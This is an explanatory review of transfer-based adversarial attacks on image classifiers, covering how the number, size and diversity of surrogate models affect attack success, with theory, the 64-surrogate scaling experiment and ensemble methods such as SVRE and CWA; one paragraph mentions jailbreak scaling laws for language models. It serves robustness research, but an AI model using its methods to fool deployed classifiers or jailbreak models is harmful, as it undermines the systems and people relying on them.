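# Surrogate ensembles in transfer attacks: how the number, size and diversity of models affect success

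## How attackers use surrogate models, and what can be scaled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, the input is a photograph that an image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list, originally labels correctly. The attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier returns a different label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires the specific wrong label the attacker chose in advance, which is much harder. Researchers use adversarial examples to measure robustness, and they usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial examples that produce the intended result.

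How an attacker finds the alteration depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output, while one with black-box access doesn't have the weights. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, divides black-box methods into those that use the model's numerical scores, those that use only its final label, and those that build the input without any contact with the model. The last kind is the transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the input on a surrogate model whose weights they have and then tries it on the target model.

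### Why an input built on one model can work on another

The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient to find whether making each pixel brighter or darker would push the model toward the wrong answer. The simplest method takes a single step in that direction. Iterative methods take many small steps and clip any change that exceeds the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. With a budget of 8/255, no pixel can change by more than 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

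This procedure doesn't involve the target. The usual explanation for why it can still work there is that models trained on similar data have similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where the predicted label changes. Much of the early evidence comes from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Yanpei Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016). They compared the gradients of five large classifiers and found them almost perpendicular to one another, so the quickest way to cause a wrong answer differs between models. But when they drew the boundaries on a two-dimensional slice through image space, the region of correct labels had nearly the same outline for all five. A change large enough to move an image out of that region on one model therefore tends to do the same on the others. Liu and colleagues plotted slices for only a single photograph, and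 they claim only a partial explanation.

The same plot suggests why transfer fails. VGG-16 had a small region of wrong labels close to the original image, and the other four networks did not, so an input in that region fools only VGG-16.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the poor transfer of iterative attacks as overfitting to the surrogate, and its results support this. An iterative attack on the classifier Inception v3 fooled that model every time, but fooled its successor, Inception v4, 22.8% of the time. A single-step attack fooled Inception v3 less often (72.3%) and Inception v4 more often (28.2%). The paper's remedy is to average the iterative attack's direction over successive steps. This raised the success rate on Inception v4 to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled Inception v3 every time.

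### One input, several surrogates

The other remedy for overfitting is to attack several models with the same input. Chuan Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (a different group from the 2016 one, despite the surnames), write the targeted version for images as follows:

minimise over x: (1/T) Σ L(f_i(x), y), subject to ‖x − x_nat‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x_nat is the original image and x is the altered image the attacker is searching for. The surrogates are f_1 to f_T, so T is the ensemble size, and f_i(x) is the output of the i-th surrogate on the altered image. The label y is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The loss L falls as a surrogate's output gets closer to y. It is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the surrogate assigns to y. The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any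 single pixel, which can be at most ε. For an untargeted attack, y is the true label and the attacker maximises the sum instead.

This formula averages losses. An attacker can instead average the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, and compute one loss from the result. Suppose there are two surrogates and only two possible labels. The first surrogate gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99, and the second gives it 0.10. The two losses are 0.01 and 2.30, and their average is 1.16. Averaging the logits first gives a combined probability of about 0.77 and a loss of 0.26, because the first surrogate's logits favor the label by more than the second's favor the other label. The loss of the averaged logits never exceeds the average of the losses, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits.

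The two rules also steer the search differently. When the attacker averages losses, the attack pushes up each surrogate's score for y in proportion to one minus that surrogate's own probability for y. In the example, these weights are 0.01 and 0.90, so nearly all the effort goes to the surrogate that still gives y a low probability. When the attacker averages logits, both scores get the same weight, 0.23.

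Dong and colleagues found that averaging logits transferred better than averaging losses, the stricter rule. They built untargeted examples on three classifiers and tested them on a fourth. When the fourth was Inception v3, averaging logits fooled it 87.9% of the time, averaging probabilities 83.3%, and averaging losses 81.9%. Averaging logits did best for every held-out model, beating loss averaging by four to nine percentage points. Three surrogates is a small test, though, and both logit and loss averaging remain in use. Later papers do not always distinguish between the averaging methods. For example, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, credit loss averaging to the 2016 paper, whose own equation averages probabilities.

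Dong and colleagues also compared finding an adversarial example to training a model, an analogy that much of the later work relies on. The surrogates correspond to the training data, and success on an unseen target corresponds to generalisation. If the analogy holds, adding surrogates should help for the same reason that adding data does, and similar surrogates should help less, as duplicated data does.

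### Number, size and diversity

An attacker who wants better transfer can increase three things. Ensemble size is the number of surrogates, T. Model size is the number of parameters in any one of them. Model diversity is how far the surrogates differ in architecture, training data or training method; a common measure is the cosine similarity of their gradients on the same image, where a lower value means more diverse. ("Input diversity", a frequent term in this literature, is something else: random resizing and padding of the image during the attack.)

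The number, size and diversity of surrogate models are hard to change independently, although each is easy to define. For example, an attacker might start with one ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image. The attacker might then add a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, then a ResNet-152 from the same family, and then a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others.

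| Surrogate added | Ensemble size (T) | Model size | Model diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the start) | 1 | about 26 million parameters | none |
| Second ResNet-50 | 2 | unchanged | up slightly: only the random start differs |
| ResNet-152 | 3 | largest member now about 60 million | up somewhat: same design, more layers |
| Vision transformer (Base version) | 4 | largest member now about 86 million | probably up most: new architecture, often new training data too |

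Only the first addition comes close to testing number alone. If ASR jumps after the last addition, the cause could be the extra model, its larger size or its unfamiliar architecture. A cleaner test of diversity would hold T at two and replace the second ResNet-50 with a transformer of about the same size. Each surrogate also adds a gradient computation to every step of the attack, so an ensemble of four uses about four times the computation of a single model if the models are similar in size.

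Published comparisons have the same difficulty. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, untargeted examples built on one ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255 fooled a vision transformer 14.5% of the time and Swin, a transformer of another design, 28.1%. Adding VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 as surrogates raised those rates to 32.2% and 65.3%, a large gain achieved without any transformer in the ensemble. But the added models also differed from ResNet-50 in architecture and size. VGG-16 has several times as many parameters, and MobileNet-v2 has a small fraction as many. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the number of surrogates.

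### The 2016 experiments and the small ensembles that followed

The idea of attacking an ensemble goes back to Yanpei Liu and colleagues. They took five classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They chose 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly and gave each a target label very different in meaning from the true one.

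Untargeted examples built on one network fooled each of the others between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted examples worked every time on the network used to build them, but the other networks returned the chosen label for only 0% to 4% of the images.

The group then built each targeted example on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. The fifth now returned the attacker's label for 46% of images when it was ResNet-50, 43% for ResNet-101, 38% for ResNet-152, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. With 100 images, a figure near 40% has a standard error of about five points, so the order among the ResNets may be due to chance, but the gap between the ResNets and GoogLeNet is too wide for that. Each held-out ResNet had the other two ResNets among its surrogates, while GoogLeNet had no network from its own family. This first ensemble result suggests that success may depend on what the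 surrogates have in common with the target as well as on how many there are.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the targeted ensemble examples changed the images more than the single-model ones did, with a root-mean-square distance of about 30 brightness levels per pixel compared with about 23. This probably does not explain the result, since Yanpei Liu and colleagues report that allowing more distortion did not help the single-model attacks. The untargeted ensemble examples were less distorted than the single-model ones, at about 17 levels, and the held-out network still labelled no more than 6% of them correctly.

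Later work has challenged the other half of the finding, that targeted examples from a single model hardly transfer. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 review which concluded that researchers had overestimated the difficulty because they stopped their attacks after too few steps. The figures in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) are consistent with this. For one pairing of surrogate and target, targeted success rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. Success depends heavily on the pairing, and the worst one ended at 1.3%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports a success rate of 78.8% from a single ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, at a perturbation budget of 16/255, and 44.8% at half that budget.

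In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, a plain ensemble of four convolutional networks made the transformers output the attacker's chosen label less than 1% of the time. The best attack using a single ResNet-50 applies learned transformations to the image at each step, and it succeeded 41.5% of the time on the vision transformer and 84.3% on Swin. The two attacks differ in method and probably in the compute they need, and Wang and colleagues caution against comparing across categories of attack. Still, the results are strong evidence that targeted transfer does not require an ensemble and that four surrogates are not enough to ensure it.

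For years after 2016, few researchers tried many more than four surrogates. Yang and colleagues put the usual number below five and attribute this to time and memory, since using 20 surrogates at every step takes five times as much computation as using four. Dong and colleagues did use eight in the untargeted attack that won a 2017 competition. Small ensembles remain common. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) attacks models in pairs, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) runs its main tests on four surrogates, with six and eight as an extra check. Chuan Liu and colleagues went up to 64 and reported a log-linear law, in which each doubling of the ensemble adds a fixed number of points to ASR.

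### What theory, experiments and deployed systems can each establish

A theorem can establish how quickly an input optimised on T surrogates approaches the best input for the whole population of models, and what that speed depends on, but only under assumptions. Chuan Liu and colleagues assume that the surrogates are independent draws from one distribution. They acknowledge that their publicly available classifiers do not strictly satisfy this assumption, and that their theorems do not directly account for their measurements. Public classifiers share training data and design ideas, so a sixty-fourth is unlikely to add as much new information as an independent draw would.

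Controlled experiments can show what caused a gain if they change one thing at a time. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) holds the attack and the target fixed and varies only how often the attack randomly resizes the image. Resizing improved transfer from ordinary surrogates and often worsened it from surrogates trained to resist adversarial examples. An experiment that mixed the two kinds could have reported almost any average effect. Even then, a result about convolutional networks from one public library may not hold for transformers, let alone for a company's system whose design is secret. Small choices in the experimental setup matter too. Wang and colleagues point out that some studies test images in floating-point form, although a real attacker would have to save them as ordinary image files, with rounded pixel values.

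Yanpei Liu and colleagues submitted their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose models and training data they did not know. The service returned labels close to the attacker's choice for 18% of the images built on four networks and 2% of those built on VGG-16 alone. Clarifai used its own list of labels, so the researchers judged by eye what counted as close. The test shows that the ensemble's advantage could carry over to an unknown system. It does not show why, because the ensemble's models were more numerous, deeper and more varied than the single surrogate, and nobody outside the company could inspect the target.

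## What theory predicts for larger and more varied ensembles

Most theory of surrogate ensembles uses an analogy from Dong and colleagues, in which the surrogates are training data, the target is test data and poor transfer is overfitting. This work uses methods from generalization theory, the study of how well a trained model performs on new data.

In this analogy, the attacker minimises the empirical loss, which is the average over the T surrogates, but transfer depends on the population loss, the average over every model the attacker might face. Let x̂ denote the image with the lowest empirical loss and x* the image with the lowest population loss. The excess loss is the population loss of x̂ minus that of x*, and the theory is mostly about how quickly it falls as T grows. The theory doesn't cover how well x* itself transfers. If no image within the perturbation budget fools most models,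 even a perfect ensemble can't produce one that does.

### If the surrogates are independent draws

Chuan Liu and colleagues assume that the surrogates are independent draws from one distribution of models and that x̂ approaches x* as the number of surrogates, T, grows. They conclude that the distance between the two images shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and the excess loss in proportion to 1/T. Four times as many surrogates would halve the distance and cut the excess loss to a quarter.

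The proof takes a few steps. The population's average gradient is zero at x*, because x* is a minimum. The surrogates' average gradient at the same point is usually a little off zero, since it averages only T random draws, and by the central limit theorem its typical size is proportional to 1/√T. Near a minimum, the gradient grows in proportion to the distance from it, so x̂ must lie at a distance of order 1/√T from x*. The population loss is level at its own minimum and rises with the square of the distance, which gives 1/T. In symbols:

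√T (x̂ − x*) → N(0, H⁻¹ C H⁻¹)

The arrow means that the distribution of the left side approaches the normal distribution on the right. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss at x*, which describes how sharply the loss curves there. C is the covariance of the individual models' gradients at x*, which describes how much the models disagree. Greater disagreement makes the error larger for a given T. The theorem treats variety as a property of the population, and a more varied population takes more draws to represent. It therefore predicts no benefit to an attacker from picking varied surrogates.

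For cross-entropy, Liu and colleagues set C equal to H, which makes the average excess loss D/2T. Here T is the number of surrogates and D is the input dimension, the number of pixel values the attacker can change. Their 224 by 224 pixel colour images have 150,528 such values. With 64 surrogates, D/2T is about 1,176, whereas the losses in their experiments lie roughly between 0 and 10. Reducing D/2T to 1 would take about 75,000 surrogates. So either the attack depends on far fewer dimensions than the image has, or 64 models are far too few for the asymptotic formula to apply.

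The factor D/2 is also doubtful because it assumes that C equals H. This holds in standard maximum-likelihood estimation, where the data come from the distribution that the model describes, but it can fail here because the label is fixed and the surrogates are random. Suppose the image has one adjustable value, and there are two equally common kinds of model. At x*, both kinds give the attacker's label a probability of 0.9, but raising the value by one unit raises the label's logit by one in the first kind and lowers it by one in the second. The gradient's variance is then 0.01 and the curvature is 0.09, so the excess loss is a ninth of what D/2T gives. If both kinds gave the label a probability of 0.1, the excess loss would be nine times what D/2T gives. The 1/T rate doesn't depend on C equalling H.

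Other assumptions affect the rate itself. The proof sets the gradient to zero at both minima, which ignores the perturbation budget. An attack often pushes many pixels to the limit ε, where the gradient at the best image can still point outward. The proof also assumes that x̂ converges to x*, although a neural network's loss surface can have many minima. Finally, it assumes that the attacker finds the best image for the ensemble. The attacker may not find it, because the gradients of many surrogates can cancel when averaged, a problem that Chuan Liu and colleagues themselves report.

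They present the theorem as motivation for their experiments and call it only "a sign of convergence", because their public models aren't strictly independent draws. Another reason for caution is that the theoretical and reported curves have different shapes. If excess loss falls as 1/T, going from one surrogate to two removes half of the initial excess, and going from 32 to 64 removes a sixty-fourth of it. Under the log-linear law they report, both steps add the same number of points to ASR. Both can be true, because ASR counts the images that cross a threshold, and many images might cross it only when the ensemble is already large. But deriving the log-linear law from the theorem would require knowing how far each image is from that threshold.

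### If the surrogates resemble one another

In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to remove the independence assumption. Their reason is that models trained for the same task tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard images wrong, so their behaviour is correlated.

They study untargeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a high loss. They define the transferability error as the population loss of the best possible adversarial example minus that of the one the attacker found. This can't be negative, and it is zero when no other image within the budget would transfer better. They first show that the error is at most twice the largest gap, over all inputs, between the population loss and the surrogates' average loss. The factor of two arises because the surrogates' average loss can be too low for the best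 image and too high for the one the attacker chose.

It remains to bound that gap, and the result has two terms:

transferability error ≤ 4 × (ensemble complexity) + (dependence term)

Ensemble complexity adapts a standard tool called Rademacher complexity. It is high if, for nearly every way of labelling the surrogates "heads" or "tails" by coin toss, some image has a high loss on the "heads" models and a low loss on the "tails" models. The set of possible inputs is then so flexible that success on the surrogates is weak evidence of success on other models. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues prove that the complexity is at most (√(2 ln 2 · l) + 1) · B · W / √T, where l is the number of layers, B limits the size of the input, W is the product of the layers' largest weight norms, and T is the number of surrogates. Quadrupling the number of surrogates halves this limit.

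Smaller weights lower it too, which is why Yao and colleagues recommend simpler surrogates when the attack overfits. A large network with small weights can be simpler in this sense, with a lower W, than a small network with large weights. But in their test on small networks, capping the weight norms very tightly produced models too crude to be useful as surrogates. Average classification accuracy under attack, where lower means a stronger attack, was 92% with the tightest cap, 78% with a moderate one and 80% with the loosest.

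The dependence term also shrinks as 1/√T if the surrogates are independent. If they aren't, it grows with the distance between the actual joint distribution of the surrogates' weights and the one that independent training would produce. Yao and colleagues consider a simplified case in which part of the ensemble is fixed and the rest varies freely. If the fixed part grows more slowly than the ensemble, the dependence term still falls towards zero. If it remains a constant share of the ensemble, the term levels off above zero, even as more surrogates of the same kind are added.

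The bound doesn't give a usable estimate of the transferability error. If the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1. But at 95% confidence, the dependence term alone is above 1 for any ensemble of 90 or fewer surrogates, even if they are fully independent and the bound's free parameter takes its most favourable value. Yao and colleagues attacked ensembles of up to 18 models, and Chuan Liu and colleagues attacked ensembles of up to 64. Bounds in learning theory are often this loose. This one supports the advice to use more surrogates and make them less alike, but it doesn't show how much either change helps.

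In a second result about diversity, Yao and colleagues split the population loss of an adversarial example, for squared-error loss, into "vulnerability", which is the loss of the models' average prediction, and "diversity", which is the variance of their predictions. Both add to the loss, but the most successful attack makes all the models agree on the wrong answer. If the true label is +1 and every model outputs −1, the variance is zero and the loss is 4, the highest possible for outputs between −1 and +1. If half the models output −1 and half +1, vulnerability and diversity are 1 each and the loss is only 2. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't maximise both parts, and in their experiments the variance was about a tenth the size of the loss or smaller. The case for varied surrogates therefore rests mainly on the dependence term.

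### How correlation limits what an average can do

A simpler calculation shows the effect of dependence more clearly. It is an illustration, not a result from any of these papers.

Suppose each surrogate's gradient at some pixel equals the population's average gradient plus an error with variance σ². Suppose also that the errors of any two surrogates have correlation ρ. The attacker averages T gradients, and the variance of the average error is

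σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/T]

The first part is the error that the models share, which averaging does not reduce. The second part is each model's own error, which averages out as more models are added. The table gives the remaining variance as a fraction of σ².

| Correlation between surrogates | T = 1 | T = 4 | T = 16 | T = 64 | No limit on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
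| ρ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Averaging 64 models with a correlation of 0.5 leaves a variance of 0.51σ², slightly more than two independent models would leave. Four models with a correlation of 0.1 leave only 0.33σ², about the same as three independent models.

The same arithmetic shows how much one unusual surrogate can add. The four models with a correlation of 0.5 leave a variance of 0.63σ². Adding a fifth model of the same kind lowers this to 0.60σ². Adding one whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' lowers it to 0.44σ², which is lower than any number of similar models could reach.

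The 64 classifiers that Chuan Liu and colleagues assembled are a fair test of how correlated real surrogates are, because the group chose them for their variety. All but two have standard ImageNet training, and the other two were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Fifty-three are convolutional networks. Eight come from the RegNet family and seven from the VGG family. Six of the VGGs form three pairs whose members differ only in whether they include batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values inside the network. The errors of such a pair are probably much more alike than those of a VGG and a transformer. A single ρ can't describe this pool, but it surely contains less information than 64 independent models would.

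The last 32 models can still help. When an attacker draws surrogates at random from a mixed pool, a larger ensemble is more likely to include at least one member of each family. In that case, some of the gain from adding models comes from greater diversity.

### If the target is a different kind of model

Both theories above assume that the target comes from the same distribution as the surrogates. Yao and colleagues defend this assumption by defining the distribution broadly, for example as all models that perform well on the task, so that any target that performs well belongs to it. But the attacker's surrogates must also be a representative sample of that broad distribution, and a set of 64 models in which 53 are convolutional networks may not be.

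Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, reject the shared distribution. Their example is an attack built on a ResNet-50 and aimed at a vision transformer. The two have the same training data, but they differ so much in architecture and training method that treating them as draws from one distribution could give misleading guarantees. The paper therefore uses two distributions, one for surrogates and one for targets, and splits the attacker's loss on targets into the loss on the surrogate distribution and the difference between the two. Loss here measures how badly the attack fails, so lower is better for the attacker. Leaving out some constants, the final bound is:

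loss on targets ≤ loss on the T surrogates + sharpness + discrepancy + sampling term

Sharpness is the most the surrogates' loss can rise when the adversarial example moves a small, fixed distance. A flat minimum has low sharpness. Intuitively, flat minima should transfer better because a target's loss surface may look like the surrogates' surface shifted slightly, and a small shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. The sampling term covers the risk that the T surrogates misrepresent the distribution they were drawn from, and it shrinks as T grows.

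Discrepancy measures how differently the two distributions respond to the same adversarial examples. In its simplest version, it is the largest difference between the average loss on targets and the average loss on surrogates, over all images within the budget that work well against the surrogate distribution. This restriction matters because two models can differ in many ways that don't affect the attack.

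In this simplest version, the bound is close to a tautology: the loss on targets is at most the loss on surrogates plus the largest possible difference between the two. An attacker also can't calculate this difference, the discrepancy, because it depends on targets they can't see. The framework is still useful because it separates the effect of the number of surrogates, T, from the effect of their type. Drawing more surrogates from the same distribution shrinks the sampling term but doesn't change the discrepancy. An attacker can reduce the discrepancy only by changing which kinds of model they draw from.

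Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend varying the surrogates in two ways. First, they mix convolutional networks with transformer-like ones, and include both ordinary versions and versions trained to resist adversarial examples. Second, for each kind of model, they save the weights at several points during a single training run and use each saved copy as a surrogate. The first approach follows more directly from the discrepancy term, since copies saved from one run share an architecture, training data and a starting point. The copies still add some variety that a single finished model would lack.

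Suppose a hypothetical attack built only on convolutional networks has an average loss of 0.1 on convolutional networks and 0.9 on transformers. Doubling the number of convolutional surrogates might lower the loss on convolutional networks to 0.05 without changing the loss on transformers. An ensemble with equal numbers of both might produce an image with a loss of 0.3 on each, which is far better against transformers but worse against convolutional networks than the purely convolutional ensemble. Diversity therefore helps when the attacker doesn't know what the target looks like, but an attacker who does know may do better with surrogates of that one kind.

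A large discrepancy doesn't prove that an attack will fail, because the bound is only an upper limit. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the ensemble of four convolutional networks usually fooled the transformer Swin when any wrong label would do, but almost never when the attacker needed a particular label. Some of that difference may arise because targeted attacks are also harder to optimise on the surrogates themselves. But it suggests that the distance between surrogates and target depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the models, so an ensemble that is close enough to a target for one kind of attack may not be close enough for another.

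## Experiments on image classifiers: what more surrogates add

Three or four surrogates usually work better than one, but adding a fortieth may not be worthwhile. The most direct evidence comes from Chuan Liu and colleagues, who attacked up to 64 classifiers at once.

### The 64-surrogate experiment

The surrogate pool contains 64 pretrained classifiers from two public libraries, Torchvision and Timm. They range from AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to large vision transformers. The seven targets include Swin transformers, ResNeXt (a relative of ResNet) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. None of these three families is in the pool.

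The attack was targeted. The group used 100 photographs and five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They doubled the ensemble size T from 1 up to 64, drew the surrogates at random from the pool, and ran each attack for 40 steps. When they plotted ASR against T on a logarithmic axis, the points lay close to a straight line:

ASR = α log T + C

If the logarithm has base 2, each doubling of the number of surrogates adds α percentage points to the success rate. C is the fitted success rate with a single surrogate, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Liu and colleagues report that C changes with the target's architecture, the target label and the hyperparameters. They find that, for a given label, α depends only on the target's architecture, so two Swin transformers with different hyperparameters would have parallel lines at different heights. This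 pattern would be useful, but seven targets are a small sample for establishing it, and the group drew fitted lines for only four of them.

The reported improvement on ordinary classifiers was over 30%. If that means percentage points across all six doublings, each doubling added more than five points on average. The strongest attack made ResNeXt-50 return "car" for 79% of images and "ship" for 77%, compared with 65% and 62% for Swin-v2, and 58% and 62% for ConvNeXt. ResNeXt may have been the easiest to fool because it has the most relatives among the surrogates. The pool contains five ResNets, two wide ResNets and eight RegNets, which use the same kind of grouped convolution as ResNeXt.

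The Swin figures are still impressive, because Wang and colleagues found that ensemble attacks do consistently well on convolutional networks but less predictably on transformers. It helped Chuan Liu's group, though, that 11 of their 64 surrogates use attention, the core mechanism of transformers.

Those 11 models make the curve harder to interpret. An ensemble drawn at random has a 17% chance of including at least one of them at T = 1, 32% at T = 2, 54% at T = 4, 80% at T = 8 and 97% at T = 16. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attack on Swin worked if and only if the ensemble included an attention-based model. Average ASR would then climb steeply with T, but only because larger ensembles are more likely to include such a model.

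Liu and colleagues also found that ASR varied a great deal at small T depending on which models they drew, as one would expect when a single surrogate might be AlexNet or a large transformer. They conclude that the law describes ensembles on average and can't predict how a particular pair of surrogates will do. ASR varied less at large T, but this is partly due to the experiment's design. Two random ensembles of 32 from the pool of 64 models share 16 members on average, and there is only one possible ensemble of 64. The experiment therefore can't measure how much ASR would vary between different sets of 64 models.

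### A fixed gain per doubling

This is a log-linear law, in which each doubling of the ensemble adds a fixed number of points to the success rate. People often call it a power law, probably because the best-known scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more training data, are power laws. Under a power law for the failure rate, each doubling would instead remove a fixed fraction of the remaining failures.

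The table compares three invented curves in which the success rate rises from 20% with one surrogate to 80% with 64. The second is a power law, with a failure rate of 80% × T^(−1/3) for T surrogates. The third is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens near 0% and 100%.

| Ensemble size (T) | Log-linear | Power law in the failure rate | Logistic in log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
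| 2 | 30% | 37% | 28% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 39% |
| 8 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 16 | 60% | 68% | 61% |
| 32 | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| 64 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 128 | 90% | 84% | 86% |
| 256 | 100% | 87% | 91% |

The power law never reaches 100%, whereas the log-linear curve reaches it at T = 256 and would exceed it at T = 512. That is impossible, so any real log-linear trend must flatten before then.

When each doubling of the number of surrogates adds a fixed gain, each extra model adds less than the one before. In the log-linear column, going from one surrogate to two adds 10 points. Going from 32 to 64 also adds 10 points but takes 32 extra models, so each adds about 0.3 points. The next 64 would add about 0.16 points each. Each further 10 points also roughly doubles the computation the attacker needs.

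The classifier data are probably precise enough to distinguish the power law from the straight line, since the two differ by up to 10 points in the middle of the range. With 100 images and five labels, there are 500 attempts for each target at each T, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of at least two points. The true error is larger because the same photographs appear under all five labels and the choice of surrogates adds variation. An experiment of this size therefore couldn't distinguish the logistic curve from the straight line, which differ by at most two points between T = 1 and T = 64, even though they give quite different predictions for 256 surrogates.

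The logistic curve also has a natural interpretation, because each photograph needs some number of surrogates before the attack on it transfers. If those numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, ASR is log-linear. If most photographs need a moderate number and few need very many or very few, ASR follows an S-curve that is almost straight in the middle. The straight line therefore summarizes the measured range well but is a poor basis for predicting ASR outside it. For example, in one of the diversity experiments in the next section, success levels off at around 20 surrogates.

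Liu and colleagues give a third description, that the loss on the targets falls exponentially with T, the number of surrogates. Taken literally, this would mean that each added surrogate removes the same fraction of the loss, so the attack would be nearly perfect long before T = 64. Their plots show a much slower decline, with straight lines fitted against a logarithmic axis for T. Liu and colleagues may mean that the number of surrogates must grow exponentially to keep reducing the loss by equal amounts.

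Some jailbreak experiments do show a power law. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports that the probability of an attack failing fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts for one strong language model, and much faster for a weaker one. Because the study varies the number of attempts on a single target model, it has no bearing on how many surrogates an attacker should use, even though both findings are called scaling laws.

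### When gradients cancel

An attacker who simply averaged the gradients of 64 classifiers might not see the log-linear curve. Liu and colleagues measured the size of the average gradient after ten attack steps, for ensembles of 1 to 30 models. With the momentum method of Dong and colleagues, it shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew, and Liu and colleagues report that the optimisation stalled. They call this gradient conflict. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinary classifiers have largely random directions, so they cancel when many are averaged.

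Geometry explains part of this. Suppose the surrogates' gradients all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, which is close to what Yanpei Liu and colleagues found for five classifiers in 2016. A step along the average of T such gradients reduces each surrogate's loss by only 1/√T as much as an equally long step along that surrogate's own gradient. For 64 models, that is an eighth as much. The average is also shorter than the individual gradients by the same factor, but this is not itself a problem, because the momentum method rescales the gradient and moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.

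Nonzero perpendicular gradients can't average to exactly zero, though. At any minimum of the average loss that lies inside the perturbation budget, the surrogates' gradients must either partly oppose each other or all be zero. A vanishing average gradient can therefore mean that the attack has found an image that is nearly ideal for every surrogate, or that it is stuck at a compromise where the surrogates' gradients are still large but cancel out. The size of the average gradient doesn't distinguish these cases, so ASR is better evidence of a stall.

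One remedy is to treat the disagreement between surrogates as noise. *Stochastic variance reduced ensemble*, or SVRE, is the attack that *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) introduced. It works in rounds:

1. At the start of a round, compute every surrogate's gradient on the current image, and the average of them all.
2. Take a series of small steps, each with one surrogate picked at random. For each step, take that surrogate's gradient at the image's new position, subtract its gradient from the start of the round, and add the average from the start.
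3. Use the direction accumulated over these steps to update the image, and begin a new round.

If the image has barely moved, the surrogate's two gradients cancel and the step follows the average. As the image moves, the difference between the two gradients corrects the step for the change in that surrogate's gradient. The attacker can therefore take many steps that stay close to the ensemble's direction instead of turning towards whichever model was used last.

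SVRE and plain ensemble averaging were compared using attacks built on four ordinary classifiers and tested on three adversarially trained ones. When both methods also used gradients designed to withstand small shifts of the image, SVRE's average success rate was 17.3 percentage points higher. The two methods did about equally well on the four surrogates themselves, so SVRE's gain was in transfer.

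Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, object that lower gradient variance does not always bring better transfer. Their alternative is the common-weakness method, CWA, which looks for an image that is close to the best image for each surrogate separately. They approximate the loss of surrogate i near its own closest optimum p_i:

L(f_i(x), y) ≈ L(f_i(p_i), y) + ½ (x − p_i)ᵀ H_i (x − p_i)

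H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of that surrogate's loss at p_i. The first term is the loss at the surrogate's own optimum, and the CWA paper assumes that it leaves little room for improvement. The second term is small if the loss surface is flat or x is close to p_i, and CWA optimizes for both.

A case with a single adjustable pixel shows why the distance between surrogates' optima matters. Suppose two surrogates have equally curved losses with optima at 0 and 10. Their average loss is lowest at 5, where the two gradients cancel. The same is true of two other surrogates with optima at 4 and 6, so an attack that uses only the average gradient can't distinguish the two pairs. But the second pair's optima are one unit from that point rather than five, which makes the excess loss 25 times smaller. An image has many thousands of pixel values and a network's loss surface has many optima,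 so a search may be able to find a place where the surrogates' optima lie close together.

To find flat regions, CWA first moves the image a short way in the direction that makes the attack worse, computes the gradient there, and uses it to improve the image. To bring the optima together, it goes through the surrogates one at a time and takes a small step for each, instead of averaging their gradients first. The order has a subtle effect, because the second surrogate's gradient is computed after the first has already moved the image. For two surrogates with gradients g₁ and g₂ and a small step size β, averaging over both orders gives approximately this total movement:

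−β (g₁ + g₂) + ½ β² ∇(g₁ · g₂)

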